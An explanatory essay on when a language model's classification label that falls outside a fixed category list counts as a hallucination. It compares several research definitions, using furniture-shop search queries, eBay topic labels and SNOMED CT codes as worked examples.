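# Labels Outside a Fixed List: When a Language Model's Classification Counts as Hallucination, and How to Score It

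## How a model's own label is matched to a fixed list

Text classification means sorting text into categories, as when an online shop sorts search queries by department or a marketplace sorts buyers' messages by subject. The categories usually form a fixed label set, a list of the categories, terms or codes that the system may return. Someone draws up this list in advance because other software relies on it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can classify text from a written instruction alone, but they may identify the right kind of thing and still give it a name that isn't on the list. Engineers and researchers often call such answers hallucinations, the common term for output that a model makes up. Whether the term fits depends on how one defines it, what the model's instructions were, and whether the label purports to come from the list.

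### The coffee table

In August 2026 Doug Turnbull, a search engineer, published a classification method that relies on made-up labels. His example comes from furniture retail and uses Wayfair's *WANDS* (2022), a public dataset of 42,994 products and 480 search queries for testing product search. Each product has one of hundreds of category paths, which run from general to specific with slashes between the levels. When a shopper types "brown coffee table", the software has to find the path for coffee tables.

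The obvious way to get a label from a fixed list is to send the model the whole list with every query and have it pick an entry. This gets expensive with hundreds of entries and many queries, and a long enough list won't fit in the prompt. Willison (2026) shared Turnbull's method in a blog post that kept Turnbull's title, *Don't classify. Hallucinate!* He thought his own blog's 1,856 tags were probably too many to give a model at once.

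Turnbull left the list out. His prompt asked a small, cheap model for a "novel, never seen before" classification that would suit the query, and showed it six sample paths so that it could copy the format. For "brown coffee table" the model wrote:

*Furniture / Living Room / Tables / Coffee*

Wayfair's list has no such path. The real one is:

*Furniture / Living Room Furniture / Coffee Tables & End Tables / Coffee Tables*

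The model's answer is a free-form label, which the model wrote in its own words without being restricted to the list. It is also an off-list label, because its exact wording does not appear in the fixed label set. A free-form label may match a listed entry by chance, and a model that has the full list in its prompt may still write an off-list label. "Off-list" describes only the wording, so an off-list label can be right or wrong in meaning.

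The remaining step, mapping, replaces a free-form label with an entry from the list. Turnbull's software compared the invented path with every real path and returned the closest, which was the correct one.

### From the label to the entry

The comparison uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. An earlier post, *semantic search without embeddings* (Turnbull, 2026), describes a simple way to produce such numbers. A shop gives every item a random list of numbers. Whenever shoppers click on two items after the same search, the shop moves those items' lists slightly closer together, and it moves the lists of dissimilar items apart. After enough searches, an apple might be at (0.1, −0.2, 0.05) and an orange at (0.09, −0.21, 0.04), with a baseball farther away. An encoder computes the numbers from an item's features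 or from a piece of text, so it can place a phrase that nobody has ever searched for, including the path that the model invented, which nobody at Wayfair had ever used.

Turnbull used a small encoder from the MiniLM family. The version on Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* page turns a sentence or paragraph into 384 numbers. The software encodes every entry of the list once and keeps the results in memory. When a free-form label arrives, the software encodes that too and takes its dot product with each entry: it multiplies the two lists of numbers position by position and adds up the products. The entry with the largest total wins. In notation adapted from *BlueGlass* (2025), a software framework for AI safety work that maps the open-ended answers of image-reading models in the same way:

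$$\mathrm{sim}(o, c_i) = \mathbf{e}_o^{\top}\,\mathbf{e}_{c_i}, \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_{c_i \in \mathcal{C}} \ \mathrm{sim}(o, c_i)$$

Here $o$ is the free-form label, $\mathcal{C}$ is the fixed label set, $c_i$ is one of its entries, $\mathbf{e}$ stands for an embedding, and $\hat{y}$ is the entry the software returns.

In this example, each text is represented by only three numbers, with invented values. The model's label is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the real coffee-table path is (0.7, 0.7, 0.1), so their dot product is 0.56 + 0.42 + 0 = 0.98. A path for end and side tables at (0.6, 0.6, 0.5) scores 0.84, and one for throw pillows at (0.1, 0.2, 0.97) scores 0.20. The label is matched to the coffee-table path because it has the highest score.

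The rule always returns an entry and does not test whether that entry is correct. If the list had contained only pillows and rugs, the rule would still have returned one of them, with a low score. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) applied nearest-entry mapping to the off-list labels that models wrote for photographs. For one model, Qwen3-VL, the mapping led to a correct class in 38.75% of those cases. The failures presumably include both misclassifications, where the model took the photograph for the wrong kind of object, and mapping errors, where the mapping sent a sound label to the wrong entry.

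Turnbull uses a language model, instead of embedding the shopper's query and comparing that with the list, because shoppers and category lists use different language. For the query "hobby horse", his model invented *Baby & Kids / Toys / Pretend Play & Dress Up / Pretend Play Toys / Hobby Horses*. This reads much more like a category path than the query does, so its embedding should be closer to that of a real category path.

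It is hard to tell from what Turnbull published how much this helps. The coffee table example is more an illustration than a test, because the correct path was one of the six samples in the prompt. The model did not simply repeat that path, possibly because it was told to write something new. When a reader asked about accuracy, Turnbull replied, without giving figures, that a very small model with mapping did slightly worse than a larger model that had the list.

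### "Hallucinate" as an instruction

Turnbull means the word in his title literally. He uses "hallucinate" to mean writing a plausible category without regard to whether it exists. An earlier version of his prompt told the model to "be creative and hallucinate a set of classifications". Turnbull explained that very small models are good enough for this step because it requires creativity and roughly the right language, and accuracy doesn't matter until the mapping.

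One reader on Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers, saw this as a sign that programming had reached the stage where people advise you to get totally wrong answers from the computer and then find a function that turns them into correct ones. Another commenter replied that the terminology had misled the first, arguing that the model classifies the query very successfully and the result only needs an extra step to match it to a predefined and rather arbitrary list. A third agreed that the answer was not totally wrong to start with.

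Both sides describe the output correctly, since the path does not exist and the model did recognise a coffee table. They disagree about which of these facts should determine whether it is a hallucination, because they define the word differently. The commenter has a good case as far as Turnbull's prompt goes. Turnbull asked for an invented category, the model supplied one, and no one received it as a real Wayfair path.

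The term "hallucination" is harder to dismiss when a model has been told to answer from a list. Kisel and colleagues gave their models a list of 1,000 classes with clear instructions to answer from it, and they report that the literature often calls answers from outside such a list hallucinations. The term is therefore used both when a model makes up a label on request and when it does so against its instructions.

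### Why a text generator can leave the list

A conventional classifier cannot produce an off-list label at all. Kasliwal and Singh (2026), in *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, compared classifiers of this type with text generators on messages between buyers and sellers at eBay, using a list of 112 topics. The conventional model reads the message and condenses it into a list of numbers, $h$. For each topic $i$ it holds a set of weights $W_i$, and it computes

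$$p_i = \sigma(W_i^{\top} h),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Out come 112 values, one per listed topic. The classifier can score the wrong topic highly, but it has no output for a topic that is not on the list, and adding one means retraining that last layer.

A text generator has no outputs for topics. It produces a label piece by piece, in tokens (words or parts of words), and each token depends on the input and on the tokens so far:

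$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X)$$

A language model writes a label as a sequence of tokens. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a thousand probabilities completely describe a classifier over a thousand labels, while a language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens spreads its probability over some $10^{470}$ different texts of a hundred tokens. The labels on a fixed list are only a few of the texts the model can write. Instructions and training can shift nearly all of the probability onto those labels, but a little remains on similar strings, and for an eBay topic such as "Pickup-Location", many of these look just like topics. Only a hard restriction on which tokens the software accepts removes that remaining probability.

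How often models leave the list varies enormously:

| Model | How the model had the list | Off-list answers |
|---|---|---|
| eBay generator, 1 billion parameters (Kasliwal and Singh) | training on 112 topics | 0.11% |
| eBay generator, 4 billion parameters | training on 112 topics | 0.14% |
| eBay generator, 8 billion parameters | training on 112 topics | 0.26% |
| InternVL3.5 (Kisel and colleagues) | 1,000 classes in the prompt | 0.9% |
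| GPT-4o | 1,000 classes in the prompt | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 1,000 classes in the prompt | 10.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 1,000 classes in the prompt | 26.8% |

Training on the list may well work better than showing it, but the two studies also differ in the length of the list and in the material (messages in one, photographs in the other). The image models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may keep to a list better. Length does seem to matter, since Kisel and colleagues saw no off-list answers with only four options. Even a short list doesn't always prevent them, though. In *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), a collection of mathematical web text, a model given seven subject labels, one of them "other", occasionally produced an eighth. *CEI* (2026), a benchmark for how well models read implied meaning, reports that models frequently go outside lists of emotions even when told not to.

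Most of the off-list labels at eBay were plausible, such as "shipping-issue" and "return-issue". The largest of the three generators invented the most distinct labels, 29. Kasliwal and Singh map frequent off-list labels to the nearest listed topic or discard them. *Nemotron-CC-Math* moved every off-list label to "other", which keeps the data tidy but loses the label's meaning.

### Four test outputs

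Four outputs from the furniture shop illustrate different cases that people tend to group together as "hallucination". Output A comes from Turnbull's demonstration, and the other three are invented examples.

Output A names the right kind of thing in words that are not on the list. Given the query "brown coffee table" and a prompt to invent a category, a model that has not seen the list writes *Furniture / Living Room / Tables / Coffee*.

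**Output B** is a listed category that is wrong. For the same query, the model returns *Furniture / Office Furniture / Desks*. This path matches one in the list exactly, but the query is for a coffee table, not a desk. A check that only looks up the label in the list will accept it. A conventional classifier can also choose the wrong listed category.

**Output C** presents an invented category as being on the list. This time the prompt contains the whole list and asks for one entry, copied exactly. The model replies that the matching entry in the shop's list is *Furniture / Living Room / Tables / Coffee*. The path is the same as in output A, but the reply now includes the false statement that it is on the list. The off-list labels in the eBay and photograph experiments are similar, though a bare label such as "shipping-issue" comes without an explicit statement that it is an official topic.

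**Output D: a listed category for an input that fits none.** Suppose someone searches for "tomato soup" in a shop that sells no food and has no category for it. The system returns *Kitchen & Tabletop / Kitchen Organization / Food Storage & Canisters*. That path is on the list, but no listed path fits the query, so the system should have returned nothing.

People produce output D as well. The list of classes in the photograph experiment has "albatross" but no "seagull", and for one picture that GPT-4o labelled "seagull", the human annotators settled on "albatross". Kisel and colleagues use the picture to show how a fixed list forces labels onto things that fit none of its classes. In a system like Turnbull's, the mapping can produce output D even when the model's own label is sensible. If the model answered the soup query with *Food / Canned Goods / Soup*, the mapping, which always returns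 some entry, would still file the soup under canisters.

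## Choosing a definition of hallucination

Whether any of these four outputs is a hallucination depends on the definition, and researchers use several. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) explains that definitions differ in what makes an output incorrect, which may be a conflict with a source text, with the facts of the world or with the instructions. They also differ in how convincing the incorrect output has to be. Some definitions require only that it be fluent, while the strictest require the model to state it with unwarranted certainty. Kim and colleagues also checked 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which errors it counts.

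### Text that the source does not support

Some definitions come from research on translation and summarisation, where every output has a source text to compare it with. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) says that a summary contains a hallucination if it includes a span of words that the input document does not support. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something in the document. In the paper's example, a news article describes Sadiq Khan as a likely rival in the race for mayor of London, and one system's summary calls him a former mayor. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the document does not contain, as when another system gives the politician Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel.

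Extrinsic hallucinations can be true. One summary correctly dated the election to 2016, as did the journalist's own summary, but the year appeared nowhere in the article. By this definition, both summaries contain hallucinations. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions when they are accurate and improve the summary. But in the summaries of 500 BBC articles that their annotators examined, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

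In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) widen the definition to any generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it cannot be verified from the source. The source depends on the task. It is the article for a summary, a table of results for a written match report, the conversation so far for a chatbot, and general knowledge of the world for many question-answering systems. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses a similar definition, describing hallucination as unfaithful information that is not fully grounded or verifiable.

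Applying the definition to the furniture shop requires deciding what the source is. The obvious choice is the whole prompt, meaning the shopper's query, the instructions and, if included, the list of categories. On that basis the invented path in output A is not a hallucination, because Maynez and colleagues expressly exclude paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document from their definition. The query mentions a coffee table, so a reader can infer that the shopper wants a table and probably has a living room in mind.

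Taking Wayfair's list as the source would not change much, because the invented path reads as a loose paraphrase of the real one. A path ending in "Glass Coffee Tables" would be different, because nothing in the query supports glass. So would one ending in "White Coffee Tables", because it would contradict the word "brown".

Output B, the listed path for desks, contradicts the query, so it is an intrinsic hallucination if we read the label as a statement about what the shopper wants. The term may seem odd for an ordinary classification mistake. Maynez and colleagues wrote their definition for summaries, which consist of statements, and a label is a statement only if we treat it as one.

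### Plausible falsehoods

People often ask chatbots questions without supplying a document, and then the natural test is whether the answer is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. They asked an open-source model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all plausible but wrong. They don't count a misspelling as a hallucination, though it is also an error. The later *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds to the definition that the falsehood is confident.

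Kim and colleagues require a hallucination to be confident. They argue that fluency no longer distinguishes hallucinations from other output, because nearly everything current models write is fluent, and that a confident error is more dangerous because it gives the reader no reason to check. They count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. The answer "Desks" would then be a hallucination, but not if the model wrote "I'm not sure, but maybe Desks."

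The output format therefore matters a good deal for a classifier. A system that returns only a label leaves the model no way to express doubt, so all of its wrong labels are confident in this sense. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of allowing doubt, using factual questions and two fairly small open models. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", the share of wrongly answered questions on which it stayed confidently wrong under every rewording fell from 36% to 4%. The share on which it never answered correctly but sometimes expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%.

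They also propose a test that someone could run on output B. The test is to reword the question about ten times, without adding hints, and check whether any version gets the right answer. If one does, they call the original error a semantic illusion, since the model evidently had access to the knowledge but applied it inconsistently. If none does and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation. The distinction has some practical value because, in their experiments, methods based on estimating uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected and about 4% of the confabulations. If a model puts "brown coffee table" under desks but gets "coffee table in brown" right, a better prompt may be enough to fix the error.

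The invented path in output A fits the plausible-falsehood definition poorly because it is hard to identify anything false in it. Turnbull (2026), in *hypothetical classifications*, calls such a path "BS that doesn't actually exist in your real taxonomy", but he had asked for a category that nobody had seen before. Kalai and colleagues allow for cases like this by saying that a trained model should avoid confident falsehoods except where they are appropriate, as when someone asks for fiction.

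They acknowledge another gap in their formal treatment, which judges an error from the prompt and the response alone. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones, nothing in the prompt shows the mistake. Turnbull's prompt also omits Wayfair's list, so the prompt and the response cannot show whether the path is on the list.

An older, approving sense of "hallucination" is much closer to Turnbull's. Ji and colleagues note that computer vision researchers first used the word for useful invention, such as sharpening a blurred image or filling in a missing part of one. Maynez and colleagues likewise write that open-ended tasks such as continuing a story require a model to hallucinate text. In this sense, output A is a hallucination and also what Turnbull asked for.

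### Answers outside an accepted set

A stricter approach leaves out both the source and plausibility, and only checks the answer against a set of accepted ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a survey of research on hallucination, write $F(q)$ for the set of all responses to a query $q$ that count as correct or acceptable. A model's response is then a hallucination if it is not in the set:

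$$\mathrm{LLM}(q) \notin F(q)$$

This definition suits classification because the fixed label set already supplies the possible answers, and software can check an answer by looking it up. It also comes closest to the practice, which Kisel and colleagues report, of calling any answer outside the list a hallucination.

The drawback is that the check compares strings and ignores meaning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a response with the same meaning as an accepted answer but a different form still counts as a hallucination. If the only accepted answer to "brown coffee table" is Wayfair's exact path, the invented path fails the check, even though every word in it also occurs in the real one.

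Li and colleagues do allow for degrees. They call a response partially correct when it shares some words with an accepted answer, and completely divergent when it shares none. This doesn't help much in the furniture shop example, because the invented coffee-table path is partially correct, but so is the listed path for desks, which contains the word "Furniture".

Much also depends on who decides which answers belong to $F(q)$, the set of accepted answers. Li and colleagues write that only responses that follow the instructions in $q$ belong to it, and Turnbull's instructions were to create a new category. By that rule, any new path that fits a coffee table is acceptable, so output A is not a hallucination. Wayfair's real path would be a hallucination, because it was among the six samples in the prompt and so wasn't new. That result is absurd for a system meant to return the real path. It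 comes from using one set of accepted answers for two different steps, when the invented path is acceptable as the model's output but not as the system's final output.

Li and colleagues also give a looser definition in the survey's introduction, where they describe hallucinations as "seemingly plausible but factually inaccurate or contextually disconnected responses". The invented path is neither inaccurate about the query nor disconnected from it, so output A is not a hallucination under this definition, although it is under the survey's stricter one.

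Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, restates an even stricter version, which comes from a proof that hallucination is inevitable. Each input $s$ has exactly one correct output $f(s)$. If $h_{i}$ is the model after training stage $i$, the model hallucinates with respect to $f$ when

$$\forall i \ \ \exists s: \quad h_{i}(s) \neq f(s),$$

that is, when at every stage of training there is at least one input that it gets wrong. This describes a model over its whole history and cannot be used to judge a single label. The proof works by constructing an $f$ that disagrees with every version of every model somewhere.

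Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion that hallucinations are inevitable. They point out that a system could answer from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would never state a falsehood, but under the strict version it would still hallucinate wherever $f$ holds some other answer, because "I don't know" would be a wrong output. Likewise, in the tomato soup search, a shop that uses the strict version has to include "no category" as a correct answer, or the model will hallucinate when it rightly declines to choose.

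### Claims checked against a reference

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, a position paper from December 2025 that they revised in June 2026, try to bring all of these definitions under one. They begin with a prompt that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination, because it contradicts the text, while one who works on factual questions might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues conclude that nobody should call something a hallucination before saying what counts as true. Their definition has five parts:

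- The **reference world model** $W$ holds what is true for the task. Formally it is a triple $(S, H, R)$, where $S$ is the set of possible states of the world, $H$ the possible histories of the interaction (instructions, dialogue, logs), and $R$ the rules for which combinations can occur. In practice it may be a document, a database, a web page or a list.
- The **view function** $V$ selects the part of that world that is relevant to an input $x$, so that $V(W,x) \subseteq S \times H$. In their examples it describes what the model can see.
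- The **conflict policy** $P$ determines which source wins when sources disagree, for instance that a database overrides text in the prompt.
- The **set of claims** $C(y)$ contains the individual checkable statements that a user can observe in the output $y$.
- The **truth function** $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ marks each claim $c$ as true, false or unknown.

An output hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false:

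$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \exists\, c \in C(y): \ T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

Liu and colleagues treat a fixed correct label as a special case, in which the truth function only checks whether the answer is in a set. Older definitions from summarisation fit their framework less well than they suggest. If a summary adds a claim that can't be verified from the document, Ji and colleagues call it an extrinsic hallucination, but Liu and colleagues' definition marks it "unknown" and doesn't count it as a hallucination. To count it as one, the truth function would have to mark every unsupported claim as false.

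For output A, the reference is Wayfair's list together with ordinary knowledge about furniture. The model's view contains the query, the instructions and the six sample paths. A reasonable conflict policy is that the list decides which paths exist and the query decides what the shopper wants. One can then extract two claims from *Furniture / Living Room / Tables / Coffee*:

| Possible claim | Status |
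|---|---|
| This query is for a coffee table. | true |
| This path is in Wayfair's list. | false |

The output is not a hallucination if $C(y)$ contains only the claim about the coffee table, but it is if $C(y)$ also contains the claim about the list, because one false claim is enough. Under this definition, the model's lack of information about the list makes no difference. In another of the paper's examples, a model with no documents to consult names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The winner was Jon Fosse, so the answer is a hallucination even though the model had no way to look it up.

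So the verdict on output A depends entirely on which claims we extract from it. Liu and colleagues leave this decision to whoever designs the evaluation and ask only that it be open to inspection. Anyone who checks free text for errors has to decide what the text claims, but they usually don't write that decision down. Extracting a claim about the list is hard to justify here, because the instructions asked for a path that did not exist yet.

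### The four outputs compared

The table applies each definition to the four test outputs, assuming that the language model wrote all four. If the mapping step turned a sensible label for soup into canisters, the model never generated the wrong path. These definitions concern generated text, so they cover that error only if read loosely.

| Definition | A: invented coffee-table path, on request | B: listed path for desks | C: invented path, presented as listed | D: canisters for tomato soup |
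|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not supported by the source (Maynez and colleagues; Ji and colleagues), with the prompt as source | No, it follows from the query | Yes, intrinsic, if the label is a statement about the query | Yes, intrinsic: it contradicts the list in the prompt | Yes, intrinsic, if the label is a statement about the query |
| Plausible falsehood (Kalai and colleagues) | No, the prompt asked for an invention | Yes, if the label is a statement | Yes | Yes, if the label is a statement |
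| Outside the accepted answers (Li and colleagues) | Yes if only listed paths are acceptable; no if any fitting new path is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At least one false claim (Liu and colleagues) | Only if "this path is in the list" is among the claims | Yes, if "this query is for a desk" is among the claims | Yes | Yes, if "this query is for canisters" is among the claims |

Output C is a hallucination under every definition, but output A is a hallucination only under some.

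Outputs B and D are more awkward. If we treat a label as a statement about the query, all four definitions make any wrong label a hallucination. A conventional classifier that picks "desks" for a coffee table would then be hallucinating too, although it cannot invent anything. The word can be used that way, but "hallucination" would then mean the same as "error".

Liu and colleagues' definition is the most useful for judging a labelling system, mainly because it requires the evaluator to separate the claim about the query from the claim about the list. The accepted-answers check takes much less work and is good for counting off-list labels, but it doesn't distinguish a label invented on request from a false statement about the list. Its result is therefore better described as an off-list rate than as a hallucination rate.

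### Wrong belief or wrong choice

Liu and colleagues separate three kinds of error for software agents, which act as well as write, so that not every wrong answer counts as a hallucination. A hallucination is a false belief about the agent's surroundings. In the other two, the agent's beliefs are correct, but it takes the wrong action (a planning error) or ignores the goal (an instruction-following error).

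In their example, an agent has to click the "Submit" button on a payment form that has only two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent tries to click "Submit" anyway. Output C is the same mistake with a category in place of a button. If the agent had read the form correctly and clicked "Cancel" through poor judgement, that would have been a planning error.

The output alone doesn't contain enough information to use this separation to show that output B isn't a hallucination. The model may have taken the query to be about a desk, which is a false belief. Or it may have recognised a coffee table and either chosen a poor entry for it or ignored the request to sort by type of product. All three would produce *Furniture / Office Furniture / Desks*.

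An evaluator can partly tell whether the model misread the query or chose the wrong label by having it state what the shopper is looking for before it names a label. Suppose the shopper wants a coffee table. If the model writes "a desk", it has made an explicit false claim about the query. If it writes "a coffee table" and then picks desks, it read the query correctly and chose the wrong label, assuming the written answer reflects how the model arrived at the label.

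Even then, the definition and the separation conflict. Answering "which entry fits best?" with "Desks" implies that "Desks" fits best, which is false. If the evaluator counts that implied claim, every planning error becomes a hallucination again. The separation holds only if the evaluator leaves out the claim that the answer is right, which almost any answer implies.

The separation exposes a real disagreement about instructions. Suppose the prompt contains the full list and tells the model to copy one entry, and the model writes the invented coffee-table path with no comment. Li and colleagues would call this a "faithfulness hallucination", their term for output that does not follow the user's instructions, and Cossio also lists deviation from instructions among the types of hallucination. Liu and colleagues would call it a hallucination only if the model was wrong about what is on the list,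 and an instruction-following error if the model had the list right but disregarded the request.

### Two other uses of "misclassification"

Research that connects hallucination with misclassification does not imply that a model hallucinates when it classifies a coffee table as a desk. Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model's errors are related to misclassifications, and another paper says that hallucination is itself a misclassification.

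Kalai and colleagues imagine a test called Is-It-Valid, in which the task is to classify a text as valid or an error. Half of the texts are valid ones from the training data, which they assume contains no errors, and half are errors picked at random. We can use any language model to take this test by classifying a text as valid when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors.

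With $G$ for the set of valid texts and $L$ for the set of texts above the threshold (the letters differ from theirs), the result is

$$\text{err} \ \geq\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|G|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat{p}(L) - p(L)|.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its misclassification rate on the test. The function $p$ gives probabilities in the training data, and $\hat{p}$ gives the model's. The quantity $\delta$ measures how far $p$ and $\hat{p}$ differ on the texts above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues show why $\delta$ tends to be small after the first stage of training.

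The bound follows from the two ways the test can go wrong. First, an error can pass as valid. The model gives each such error a probability above $1/|E|$, so it generates these errors at least as often as they appear among the random errors in the test. Second, a valid text can fall below the threshold. The total probability the model gives to texts below the threshold is within $\delta$ of their total probability in the training data. Valid texts account for at most $|G|/|E|$ of the model's total, since none of them has a probability above $1/|E|$, and errors make up the rest. Adding the error probabilities from the two cases gives the bound, with a factor of 2 because each kind of mistake concerns only half of the test.

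A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If the model misclassifies 20% of the test texts and $\delta$ is zero, its generated answers must be wrong at least $0.40 - 2/364$ of the time, or about 39%.

Here, the model misclassifies candidate texts, and the only two classes are "valid" and "error". A summary of a talk by Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (which shares its title with the paper he co-wrote), states that pretrained models must hallucinate when they meet content they cannot classify as valid or invalid. Out of context, this could be mistaken for a remark about classifiers.

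The theory does cover picking from a list, but only as a source of errors in general. When every question has $K$ options and exactly one is right, Kalai and colleagues show that

$$\text{err} \geq 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\text{opt},$$

where $\text{opt}$ is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given type can reach on the Is-It-Valid test with any threshold. For a list of 500 categories the factor in front is 1.996. A wrong pick such as output B falls under this theorem as an error. The theorem doesn't make it a hallucination, because Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as one special case of errors.

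Their result on arbitrary facts may be more relevant to off-list labels. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn, so a model can only reliably get right the ones that appear often enough in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in that data appear exactly once, they expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays after its first stage of training. The exact wording of a shop's category path is similarly arbitrary. Nothing about coffee tables indicates whether Wayfair's second level is "Living Room" or "Living Room Furniture", so a model that has not seen the list can get the kind of furniture right and the wording wrong.

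*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) uses "misclassification" in yet another sense. A model can legitimately write from the evidence it is given or from what it learned in training. The misclassification occurs when a system releases unsupported text as if evidence supported it, so the two classes are "supported" and "unsupported".

Some definitions of hallucination depend little on whether the answer is true. In one test, Hintsanen gave three models 100 questions without any context and counted every reply except an abstention as a hallucination, even if it was correct. Without an instruction to abstain, all three models had a hallucination rate of 100%. By that standard, a model hallucinates if it names the right category from memory when the prompt contains no list.

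Hintsanen's remedy is a score that blocks poorly supported answers:

$$S = 1 - \frac{a + b + c}{3}$$

Here $a$ is the agreement among three attempts at the same question, $b$ is the similarity of the answers when the question is reworded, and $c$ is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the supplied context. The system withholds the answer if $S$ is above 0.55. If the prompt contains the shop's full list, the listed path for desks gets the highest possible $c$, because all its words are in the list. If the three attempts also agree and $b$ is 0.5, then $S$ is about 0.17, and the system releases the desk path as a well-supported answer to a search for a coffee table.

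## Deciding what an off-list label claims

Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the invented coffee-table path is a hallucination only if it claims to be in Wayfair's list, and the path alone doesn't show whether it does. In ordinary conversation, what an answer claims depends on the question. If a friend wants a name for her new band and you suggest "The Wet Floors", you haven't claimed that a band of that name exists, but you would be claiming it if you gave the same answer when she asked who played at the festival last night. A model's label works in much the same way, so an evaluator should read the model's instructions before deciding what the label claims.

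### Three instructions

Turnbull asked the model for a new category, so the path is only a claim that this category would suit a search for a brown coffee table. If the model had written *Outdoor / Garden Sheds*, that claim would have been false and the query misclassified. But the answer cannot be wrong about Wayfair's list, because Turnbull did not ask about the list. The path looks like a real one only because the model was imitating the samples in the prompt. The same reasoning applies when someone asks the model what the shopper wants without mentioning a list.

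If the prompt contains the list and tells the model to pick an entry, an off-list label breaks an instruction. It is less clear whether the label also makes a false claim. Output C does, because the model stated that its path was in the shop's list, but a bare label contains no such statement. An answer to "Which of these fits best?" arguably implies that the answer is one of these, but people don't always follow that rule. Someone asked whether a colleague is angry or sad may well reply "disappointed", and nobody would conclude that they had misheard the options.

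In the benchmark *CEI*, seven models read 300 short scenes and had to choose the speaker's emotion from a list of eight, such as joy, anger and trust. Of the 2,100 answers, 46 were off the list, half of them from GPT-5-mini. Some were "pride", "gratitude" and "disappointment", emotions missing from the list that a model could name because it had understood the scene. The most common was "sarcasm", with ten cases, which is a poorer answer because sarcasm is a way of speaking, not an emotion. The researchers replaced 44 of the 46 with the nearest listed emotion, so "gratitude" became joy and "sarcasm" became disgust. They marked the other two, which were garbled, as wrong. They don't call any of the 46 hallucinations, which seems reasonable because "pride" is a description of the speaker, not a claim about the list.

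The eBay models differ slightly because they learned their list in training. The largest wrote off-list topics for 100 of 39,172 test messages, most often "shipping-issue" and "shipping-label". Kasliwal and Singh call these labels "out-of-vocabulary" and object to them because software that expects one of 112 topics cannot use any other. Here too, "shipping-issue" is probably a fair description of the message. But it sounds so much like an official topic that someone who saw it in a sales report would assume it was on eBay's list.

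A prompt can also name a coding system without listing its codes. Hospitals use such systems to record diagnoses and findings in a form that software can count and compare. SNOMED CT, one of the largest, gives pneumonia the code 233604007. It has hundreds of thousands of entries, too many for a prompt, so a developer may ask for the SNOMED CT code for pneumonia and rely on what the model learned in training.

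Giving a number as a SNOMED CT code implies that SNOMED CT contains it. "Shipping-issue" is informative even though eBay has no such topic, but a number that is not in SNOMED CT identifies nothing. An invented code is therefore a hallucination in a way that an invented shop category is not. This holds even if the model has not seen the list, since it could have answered "I don't know". The exception is a prompt that asks for made-up codes, for instance to test whether a hospital's software rejects them.

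### If users see only the output

One could reply to this argument that we should judge an output by what it conveys to the people who read it. A shopper never sees Turnbull's prompt, so if a made-up path appears at the top of a web page, she will take it for a real department of the shop.

Liu and colleagues' definition gives this reply some support because it counts the claims a user can observe in the output. Hintsanen's view that the failure lies in releasing an unsupported answer rather than producing it also gives the reply some support.

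An output often claims nothing on its own. Kalai and colleagues got three wrong birthdays from a model: "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". These pairs of numbers are false statements about a birthday only because the prompt asked for one. The prompt also said to answer only if the birthday was known, so each reply implied that it was. Anyone who calls these replies hallucinations is using the prompt to interpret them.

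A defender of the reply could grant this and say that users know their own questions, but not the instructions a developer has hidden from them. That is a fair point, so it matters which outputs reach the user. In Turnbull's system, the invented path goes only to the mapping software, which treats it as a description to match and not as a listed path. The shopper gets the real path that replaces it. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of artificial patient records, takes a similar precaution by discarding every SNOMED CT code the language model proposes and looking up the concept by name.

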